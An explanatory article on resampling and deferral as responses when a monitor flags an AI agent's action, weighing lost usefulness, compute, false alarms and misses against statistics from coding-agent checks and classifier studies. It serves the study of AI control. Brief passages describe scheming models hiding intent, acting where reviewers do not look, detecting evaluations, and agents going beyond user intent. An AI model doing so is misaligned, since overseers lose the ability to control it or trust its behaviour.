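# Resampling and deferral as responses to suspicious AI actions: what they cost in usefulness and compute

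## What resampling and deferral are, and why they cost something

Resampling and deferral are two responses to an AI system that is about to do something suspicious. In resampling, the operator's software discards the suspicious action and draws another from the same model. In deferral, the software hands the action, or the whole task, to a person or to a different model that the operator trusts more but is usually weaker. Both responses let a capable model keep doing most of the work under supervision. However, they add computation and waiting time, and the work is sometimes worse than what the capable model would have produced alone.

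The everyday case comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands on a programmer's computer, often for hours at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company supervises its coding agent, Claude Code, and includes an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Claude Code now has a second model that reviews such commands before they run. It would block this one because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

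If the agent understood the user correctly, though, the block prevents no harm and delays work the user wanted.

### The terms

The agent in this example is the *untrusted model*, the capable model that does the work and might act harmfully on purpose. "Untrusted" means only that nobody has shown that it is safe. A *trusted model* is one that its operators judge unlikely to cause harm on purpose, usually because it is less capable. It can still make mistakes, often more than the untrusted model does. A *check* is any classifier, model or test that accepts or flags a proposed action.

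Many checks give each action a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a *threshold* chosen by the operator. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied a deliberately simple case. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a classifier scored how likely each sentence was to describe an injury to a character. They set the threshold very low, at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier then let through only two or three of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a test set, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

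A harmless action that the check flags is a *false alarm*. A harmful or wrong action that the check accepts is a *miss*. For a given check, reducing one generally increases the other. Claude Code's check has two stages. Anthropic reports that the first, a fast filter, flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent and misses rose to 17 per cent. The miss rate is much less precise than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, compared with 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff for the false-alarm rate.

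The literature uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. For Anthropic and for Ziegler and colleagues, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. In research on verifiers, which are checks that decide whether a proposed solution is correct, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is a wrong solution that passes, which is a miss. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term this way, as does *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), where the false positive rate is the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong candidate. A low false positive rate in a product announcement therefore means that the check raises few false alarms, while in a verifier paper it means that the check misses few errors.

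### Four responses to one flag

Suppose the check flags the command to delete the server branches, but the user did want them deleted. The flag is a false alarm, and the loss in usefulness and compute depends on how the system responds.

If the check accepts no action, the software could simply stop without returning one, which is called *abstention*. Neither the deletion nor the rest of the task then gets done. Even a small false-alarm rate would end many long sessions early. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, about one in three sessions with 100 harmless checked actions would end early, if false alarms are independent. Anthropic gives this as the reason a single flag does not end a session in Claude Code.

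Resampling takes fewer resources than deferral. In its simplest form, the model receives the same input again and may produce a different command because its output is partly random. Coding products usually add information to the retry. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is instructed to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent may act freely, and 720 needed review because they crossed its boundary. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other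 three it stopped and asked the user.

A retry after a false alarm therefore takes some computation and a little time, and it can also produce a less useful action. In the branch example, a second draw might delete only the branches on the user's own machine, or print a list for the user to review. Either would pass the check without doing what the user asked. This failure is easy to overlook because the session continues and appears to have succeeded.

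Redrawing also works only if the check will accept some version of the right action. Stroebl and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than misses because the system can keep generating until a correct solution gets through. They allow that a check might reject every correct solution to a task, but leave open whether this happens in practice. Something close to it happens with coding agents. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code, the check by default treats only the working directory and the servers already configured for the current project as trusted. It blocks attempts to send code to a company's other repositories, or to write to a team's cloud storage, until somebody lists those destinations as trusted. If the task is to send code to an unlisted repository, the check will flag the action however many times the system redraws. Giving the check more information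 solves the problem. The wording of the user's request, for example, can determine whether a flag is a false alarm. Under the same rules, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites a project's shared history), but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

The software could also hand the step to a trusted model. Deleting branches is easy, so a weaker model would probably do it as well as the stronger one, and the false alarm would add one extra call. More usefulness is lost when the step is harder or the weaker model keeps the job for longer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains, for example, that when a safety check flags a request to Claude Opus 5, the app re-runs it on a less capable model, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. Handing over the step doesn't clarify an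 ambiguous request, either. The trusted model receives the same words about old branches and may misread them in the same way, without any bad intent.

Asking a person is also a form of deferral. It is the best one for the branches, since only the user knows which branches they meant, but it delays the work, and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. In Claude Code, the agent retries after a refusal. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface.

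People's attention is also limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic sells the check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the comparison may understate how careful people are with their own projects. The testers also saw mostly routine prompts. A person who sees only the few actions that a check has already flagged has an easier job. In the Codex snapshot, that person would have faced three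 questions instead of 720.

Too many false alarms can also lead to more misses, because users who tire of interruptions switch the supervision off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which could include almost anything.

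### The two extremes

All such systems lie between two simpler arrangements. At one extreme, the untrusted model works unchecked. Coding products offer this as a setting, which Codex labels Full Access. There are no false alarms or extra calls, but every harmful action the model attempts goes ahead unless something else prevents it. *Usefulness* means how much of the intended work gets done compared with this arrangement. At the other extreme, the trusted model does everything alone. The untrusted model can do no harm because nobody runs it, but usefulness falls to what the weaker, trusted model can achieve.

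How much usefulness falls depends on the task. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that tasks very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence, and gives simple factual questions, summaries and brainstorming as examples. For such tasks, an operator can use the trusted model alone and lose little.

On harder work the gap is real, and extra computation may not close it. One might hope that a weak model with many attempts and a good test could match a strong model with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues set out when it cannot. If the strong model is right on its first try more often than the weak model is right among the solutions that pass the test, then no number of redraws will let the weak model catch up:

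P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct, given that its solution passed)

In experiments on two sets of short programming problems, solutions that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models than from stronger ones. Several of the weaker models showed this gap when compared with GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

With deferral, the threshold moves a system from one extreme to the other. Let Z be the *acceptance rate*, the share of proposed actions that the check accepts, and let t be the usefulness of the trusted model on the actions that the check flags. If all actions count equally and none affects the others, then

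usefulness = Z + (1 − Z) × t

At Z = 1 the untrusted model does everything, and at Z = 0 the trusted model does. If the check accepts 90 per cent of actions and the trusted model manages 60 per cent of the work on the rest, usefulness is 0.96. With resampling alone, fewer draws pass as the threshold drops, and eventually none do. The system then abstains, and usefulness falls to zero because no trusted model takes over the task. Lost usefulness and added computation both count towards the *alignment tax*, the extra burden of a safe system compared with an equally capable one built without regard to safety.

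### What the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on how resampling and deferral affect usefulness and compute comes from fields where researchers do not assume that the model is hostile. Verifier research deals with wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems. Research on learning to defer trains systems to hand an expert the cases they would probably get wrong, and research on agent reliability counts failures over long tasks. Companies also report figures from their own products. In nearly all of this work, the harm comes from an unintended mistake by the model or deliberate misuse by its user.

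Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user would approve, it misjudges what an action will affect, instructions planted in a file or web page hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned Claude Code's check for the first two, because its internal testing had produced examples of both. Products that switch to a weaker model mostly guard against misuse by the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safeguards aimed at people who might seek help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards aimed at suspicious hacking requests.

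A model that works against its overseers may behave differently. Trębacz and colleagues state that their reviewer should not be treated as a protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model might submit a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check and where 93 per cent of the actions in their snapshot took place. Testing may not expose it either. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the AAP press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The *Singapore Consensus 2026* treats the control of systems that may undermine their own oversight as a separate problem, and lists as an open research question how people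 and weaker, relatively trusted systems can monitor smarter, untrusted ones.

The false alarm figures should carry over to such a model fairly well, because they describe harmless work, which would still be most of what it did. Miss rates carry over less well. Resampling often removes an unintended mistake, since the mistake was partly due to chance, but a model that intends a harmful action can propose it again in the next sample or wait for a later step.

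## How lost usefulness is measured against harm caught

Testers measure the false alarm rate on harmless actions and the miss rate on harmful ones. The number of actions that a check blocks in ordinary use cannot replace either rate. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure would be the same if every block had been a false alarm.

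### Two sets of runs

To measure both lost usefulness and harm caught, a tester needs two sets of runs whose contents are already known. The first set, honest runs, contains ordinary, harmless work, so every flag is a false alarm. The tester finds the lost usefulness by comparing the model's results on these runs with and without the check. The result also depends on whether the tester gives credit for answers that a trusted model supplies after a flag. The second set contains known harm. The share of that harm the check flags is the *catch rate*, which many papers call recall, and the rest is the miss rate. The tester needs both sets because a check could achieve a perfect catch rate by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

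Ordinary use rarely includes enough harmful actions to measure how many are caught. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability on OpenAI's internal traffic, but it contained too few dangerous cases to measure safety, so they added synthetic ones. Codex's reviewing model approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to act outside the sandbox. It denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user intended, for example by transferring data or weakening security settings.

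Anthropic tested Claude Code's check on two sets of harmful actions. The first contained 52 real actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The second contained 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders. The check missed 17 per cent of the first set and 5.7 per cent of the second.

Neither figure establishes how often the check misses harm in practice. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 also exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may miss a larger share of those. The 1,000 generated attempts give the rate to within about one and a half percentage points, but only for one type of harm in the forms that the generated cases took. Anthropic warns that the miss rate on a different constructed set "should not be taken as the miss rate on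 real traffic".

The honest set can contain errors too. Trębacz and colleagues counted a request as legitimate if the user approved it. Since users approve almost every prompt, the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the 0.9 per cent it denied. The rate also depends on the denominator, and denials make up only 0.07 per cent of all the agent's actions, most of which stay inside the sandbox.

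Output figures from real use are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted the automated check, its users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). This may be because they are interrupted less, or because more productive programmers chose to use it. The figure also does not measure how much more they would have completed with no check at all.

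### Choosing a threshold

If a check produces scores, the tester can run it once over both sets and then calculate the catch rate and the false alarm rate for any threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both rates. Plotting one rate against the other gives an ROC curve, and the operator has to choose a point on it.

Anthropic's two stages illustrate this trade-off, although the second stage re-examines actions instead of moving a threshold. Compared with the first stage alone, the full check raises about eight fewer false alarms per 100 harmless actions but misses about ten more of every 100 real dangerous ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,000 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If one in 100 is dangerous, it prevents about 80.

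A simple formula covers the general case. Let h be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Let H be the average damage from a miss, and r the usefulness lost through one false alarm. Then

average cost per action = h × m × H + (1 − h) × f × r

Operators can measure m and f by testing. H is a matter of judgement, and h is usually unknown for a model that might act harmfully on purpose. r depends on how the system responds to a flag. If a false alarm ends a long session, r is large, and the operator may have to accept more misses to keep false alarms down. r is small when another attempt can replace the rejected work with little loss, so the operator can then set a very low threshold for flagging.

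### Filtering stories for injuries

The story experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early controlled measurement of how much usefulness is lost to such a threshold when rejected work can be replaced. Their generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model further trained on fan fiction, read three sentences and wrote a fourth, which the smaller classifier scored for injury. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, and any sign that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The software replaced each rejected sentence with a newly generated one, and returned nothing after 100 rejections.

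The researchers measured usefulness by asking raters to compare two continuations of the same passage, one from the filtered generator and one from the unfiltered generator. Raters chose the better one or called them equal, and a tie counted as half a win for each. A 50 per cent preference for the filtered text therefore means that filtering caused no loss of quality on average. If the filter rejected all 100 attempts at a continuation, the comparison counted as a loss for the filtered generator.

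Because having people rate new text at every possible threshold would have been slow, the researchers collected ratings for between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered sentences per passage, with more pairs for passages that rarely produced an acceptable sentence. They could then simulate any threshold by keeping only the sentences that would have passed it and counting how often raters had preferred them. To make the check as strict as possible within a fixed limit on lost usefulness, they chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for preference stayed above 48 per cent.

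They checked the chosen thresholds by having raters compare new filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 passages. To measure misses and false alarms they used a separate set of 100,033 sentences that people had labelled, of which 2,447 were injurious. Only a small share of the sentences were injurious, but the sample was large enough to provide both the harmless and the harmful cases. Four versions of the classifier, trained on different mixtures of examples, gave similar results:

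| Version | Threshold | Misses (of 2,447) | False alarm rate | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00174 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% ± 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.00208 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% ± 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.00174 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% ± 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.00180 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% ± 0.67 |

Three of the four confidence intervals for preference include 50 per cent. The interval for version 3 ends just below it, which suggests a real but very small loss.

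The classifier rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences, yet the filtered text was almost as good as the unfiltered text, so the false alarm rate is not the same as the usefulness lost. If the software had returned nothing whenever the classifier rejected the first sentence, and each of those cases had counted as a loss, preference for the filtered text would have fallen to about 36 per cent. Redrawing rejected sentences recovered nearly all of this difference because most passages can continue in many acceptable ways. Redrawing also took extra computation. The classifier rejected 50 to 60 per cent of the sentences drawn in this process, since difficult passages needed more draws per accepted sentence.

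An average preference can hide uneven losses. A filter that had no effect on 98 per cent of passages and returned nothing for the other 2 per cent would score 49 per cent, close to the results in the table. Some passages in the experiment produced no acceptable continuation, including one in which monsters turn on a group of soldiers. For a coding agent, a similar average could mean that the check blocks one type of task completely. Preference is also less sensitive when raters cannot tell two sentences apart, because ties pull the result towards 50 per cent.

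Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to the strict thresholds that this task allowed, and say that other open-ended tasks need testing. Usefulness may fall further on tasks with fewer acceptable answers. A story can continue in thousands of ways, but a program has to meet its specification, and a request to delete particular files has few correct answers that could replace a rejected one.

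The miss rate also differs from the rate at which injuries reach the reader. About 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences were injurious before filtering. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that between 2.2 and 4.9 in every 100,000 were injurious after filtering, depending on the version, which is roughly 500 to 1,100 times fewer. They gave each passage in the test set more weight the lower its acceptance rate, because simply counting accepted sentences would underrepresent passages where the classifier rejects most continuations, even though redrawing usually produces an accepted sentence for those passages too. The confidence intervals for the four estimates start at zero, and the highest reaches 10 in 100,000. The researchers thought these intervals were probably too narrow, because a few unobserved misses on heavily weighted passages would raise the rate substantially.

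### Why rare misses are hard to measure

Two or three misses are too few to rank the classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best version missed only one fewer sentence than the worst, in a test set of 100,000. The labels are also uncertain. Across all four versions, only four different injurious sentences got through, and the researchers considered just one of them clearly injurious. The people labelling the test set disagreed about 391 sentences, so a few wrong labels could have changed the miss rate considerably.

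A test with no misses at all still leaves some uncertainty, which is easy to calculate. Suppose that a check misses a fraction p of harmful actions and that the test contains n independent ones. The probability of catching them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983.

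A tester needs about 3,000 harmful trials without a miss to claim a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, and 299 to claim one below 1 per cent. Small tests support only weak claims. In an example from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), no failures in 20 cases leaves an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the failure rate. If Claude Code's check had caught all 52 real dangerous actions, the upper limit on its miss rate would still have been 5.6 per cent. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by trial and error, requires about 45 clean runs to claim a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence.

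When measuring misses, the tester counts only harmful trials towards n. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones in real traffic means reviewing about three million actions. Each miss raises the number of harmful trials needed to show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, to about 4,700 after one miss and about 6,300 after two. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.26 per cent for the story classifiers with two misses and 0.32 per cent for the one with three, so 2,447 injurious sentences were not enough to show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent.

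These numbers assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which the check will be used. A thousand near-copies of one dangerous command provide little more evidence than the original. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits reports in which AI developers gave a zero or near-zero result. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither the number of attempts nor the number of tasks can simply be used as n in the formula. The audit also notes that a reported 0 per cent may be rounded, so it supports no bound without a denominator.

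Clean results also become less informative as harm becomes rarer. Kaur considers a model that passes 520 tests without a harmful output. This result favours a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean, independent tests cannot favour a rate half as high by a factor of two. If a model recognises tests and behaves well throughout them, more trials add little information because its responses all follow from one decision.

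### Estimating rates too low to count

Later researchers have tried to learn more from each trial than whether it passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, even if it had not yet produced one. They then used the riskiest queries to forecast the risk across a much larger number. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but 900 pass-or-fail tests without a failure would still be consistent with as many as 300 failures in 90,000 queries. The method assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones, and the researchers did not study what happens when the population changes. It also underestimated the risk in about a third of their misuse forecasts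 for the single riskiest query, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested another approach, adaptive multilevel splitting. It divides a rare event into less rare stages and estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before. If an event has three stages and each of these probabilities is 1 per cent, the event's overall probability is one in a million. A few thousand samples at each stage can then replace the millions that direct sampling would need. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts the idea to language models. Text consists of separate words, which makes it difficult to move gradually towards a rare event. The method therefore works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

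The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) works with the model's own text. It periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, using the model's internal state as a guide. In the paper's safety-related tests, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling and needed no additional training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to estimate how often rare outputs occur and to study what they have in common.

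The rare event for a check's miss rate would be a harmful output that the check accepts. Estimating its probability requires a more reliable way to recognise harm than the check itself. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could do this, but only for tens of thousands of outputs, not the hundreds of millions a deployed system might produce. Better sampling reduces the number of outputs people must judge, but they still have to judge them correctly.

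Other work concerns how much testing is enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives the minimum number of failure-free responses needed to certify the risk of an agent that works in several steps. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the combined probability of all failure types that testers have not yet seen, and the bound remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. If many failure types have appeared exactly once, others probably remain undiscovered. The paper tests the bound on 4,961 recorded coding-agent sessions whose failures are already labeled, so the true probability of an unseen type is known exactly. Each of the 1,000 simulated tests draws 3,000 sessions at random. Because every test draws from the same fixed collection, the experiment does not show how the bound would perform if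 users began giving the agent new kinds of work.

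## Resampling from the same model

In the story experiment, resampling prevented nearly all the loss of quality that the filter would otherwise have caused. How well it works on other tasks depends on what else the model might produce for the same input and how many of those outputs the check classifies correctly. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling, and its effect on the output can be found with a short calculation.

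### What redrawing does to the output

Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces the output y for a given input. Let c(y) be 1 if the check accepts y and 0 if it flags it. The acceptance rate Z is then the total probability of all the outputs that the check accepts:

Z = Σ p(y) × c(y)

The software returns y on the first draw with probability p(y)c(y). It returns y on the second draw only if the check flagged the first, which happens with probability 1 − Z, so the probability is (1 − Z) × p(y)c(y). Each further draw adds another factor of 1 − Z. The sum over all draws is

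p(y)c(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y)c(y) / Z

because the series in brackets adds up to 1/Z. The average number of draws is also 1/Z, which is about 1.1 when the check accepts 90 per cent of outputs and 10 when it accepts 10 per cent. If the software gives up after N draws, it abstains with probability (1 − Z)^N.

Redrawing therefore removes the flagged outputs and makes every other output more likely by the same factor, 1/Z. It does not make the model better at the task, and errors that the check misses become more likely by the same factor as correct answers.

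Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used this formula to limit how far filtering can move a common measure of a language model's quality, the loss per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to text that people wrote. The check in their calculation accepts every text with at least some small probability e, even a text it would normally reject. So c(y) is at least e. Because Z is at most 1, the filtered model still produces any text with at least e times its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

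increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(e) / n

If e is one in 100 million and a text has 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.18 per token, from about 2.4 for the unfiltered model. Here e is the lowest chance of acceptance for any single text, which can be far below Z, the share of texts that the check accepts. If the check never accepts a flagged text, e is 0 and the bound sets no limit. The filtered model then cannot produce flagged texts, and its loss on accepted texts falls slightly, by −ln(Z)/n, where n is the number of tokens.

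Welbl and colleagues present the bound as a warning, because a classifier that flagged every text mentioning female actors would still satisfy it. The penalty applies once per text, so in a long text the penalty per token is very small. The loss would barely change even if the model had practically stopped writing about women in film. Loss per token, like an average preference, can therefore fail to show that a whole category of work is blocked.

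Their own filter drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a low enough toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. Raters found the filtered text as comprehensible and grammatical as the unfiltered text. The researchers also measured how often a separate classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. With the filter, this share fell from 44 to 5 per cent for harmless prompts, but only from 87 to 31 per cent for toxic prompts. Toxic prompts produced more toxic continuations, so the filter had fewer non-toxic ones to choose from.

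### When many proposals are bad

The share of bad proposals matters as much as the quality of the check. Suppose a check has a miss rate m of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate f of 5 per cent, and let h be the share of proposals that are harmful or wrong. Then

bad share of accepted outputs = h × m / [h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − f)]

| Bad proposals | Acceptance rate | Average draws | Bad share of accepted outputs |
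|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.2% | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 5.4 | 48.6% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10 | 100% |

The check is equally good in every row, reducing the ratio of bad outputs to good ones by a factor of (1 − f)/m = 9.5. That is a large improvement when bad proposals are rare, but when all proposals are bad, resampling can't produce a good one and only adds chances for a bad one to pass the check.

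If every proposal is bad and 10 per cent escape flagging, stopping at the first flag is safer than redrawing. A bad output gets through 10 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent with up to ten draws and always with unlimited draws. Only abstention or deferral can help in this case. When half of all proposals are bad, redrawing without limit raises the chance of a bad output from 5 to 9.5 per cent, compared with stopping at the first flag. When 1 per cent are bad, the chance rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent, a small increase in return for finishing nearly every task.

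Repeated flags give an operator some indication of h. Suppose that on 99 per cent of tasks one proposal in 100 is bad, and that on the other 1 per cent every proposal is bad. With the check above, one flag raises the probability that the task is of the second kind from 1 to 13 per cent, a second in a row raises it to about 70 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent. Claude Code's rule of turning to the user after three refusals in a row is consistent with this calculation. Repeated flags can also mean that the check rejects every version of the right action, as with the unlisted repository. In both cases, another draw from the same model is unlikely to help.

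### The ceiling set by misses

If a check made no errors, more draws could only help. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much they could help using *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one draw is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

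High coverage is of little use if the system cannot tell which draw is correct. On a set of mathematics problems without automatic tests, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems it answered correctly in at least one draw) rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 draws to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from selecting a correct answer for 40.5 per cent of problems to 41.4 per cent.

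Iyengar derives a formula for success after N draws as part of SPLIT, a method for dividing a fixed budget between generating answers and checking them. Let a be the probability that a draw is correct and the check accepts it, and let s be the probability that the check accepts a draw, whether or not it is correct. For a single task, s is the acceptance rate Z. The probability that the system returns a correct answer is

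S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the probability that an accepted answer is correct, and it does not depend on N. The second is the probability that the check accepts at least one draw, which approaches 1 as N grows. Success can therefore never exceed a/s. In the example where half of all proposals are bad, a is 0.475 and s is 0.525. Success rises from 47.5 per cent with one draw to 70 per cent with two and 88 per cent with five, and levels off at 90.5 per cent. The remaining 9.5 per cent are misses, which more draws cannot remove.

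The ceiling may hardly matter with only a few draws. Iyengar shows that misses reduce success by at most the number of draws times the average miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, misses reduce success by at most one percentage point over ten draws. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the model's coverage and the check's ROC curve.

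The best threshold therefore depends on how many redraws the operator allows. Iyengar tested this on 492 software problems, using recorded attempts by a coding agent and a model that scored each attempt. With one attempt per problem, rejecting everything that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the check rejected some correct solutions with no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT selected no check with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more. This selection assumes that a wrong solution is no worse than none, so an operator concerned about harm would have reason to be strict even with a single attempt.

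### Why later draws are worse

Stroebl and colleagues did penalize wrong answers. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to older sets. They treated the original tests as the check and used the extended tests to determine whether a program was really correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a miss. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not catch this because they contained only whole numbers.

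The researchers generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem with each model, then simulated a system that returns the first program to pass the original tests. Returning a correct program earned one point, returning an incorrect one lost between zero and eight points depending on the scenario, and returning nothing scored zero. They shuffled the order of the programs 1,000 times and averaged the scores. When an incorrect program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, although the calculation did not count the compute used. Across their experiments, the best limit was often below ten attempts, and it was zero when the penalty for an incorrect program was high enough.

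The tenth draw is riskier than the first, even though the model does not remember its earlier attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Most easy tasks end after one or two draws, so the tasks that reach a tenth draw are mainly hard ones, on which the model is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model that has two kinds of task. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87 per cent of the time. The other 42 per cent are hard and it solves them 13 per cent of the time. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The probabilities for each draw, if the check has flagged all earlier ones, are then:

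| Draw | Task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

On the third draw, the system is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws. If the harm is ten times as large, even the first draw has a negative expected value, and the system should not attempt the task.

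These results come from short problems, tests written by people, and models that are now old. The experiment also left out false alarms almost entirely, because the researchers removed tasks on which correct programs failed the original tests. Other test suites do reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues tested solutions known to be correct for 122 competition problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one correct solution failed. The best number of attempts also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command models, the risk of a miss rose more slowly with each attempt, so more attempts were worthwhile when a miss did little harm. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

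Regardless of these details, if tasks differ in difficulty and the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, the average quality of accepted answers will usually fall with each redraw. An operator can respond by lowering the suspicion threshold after each flag or by allowing only a few draws.

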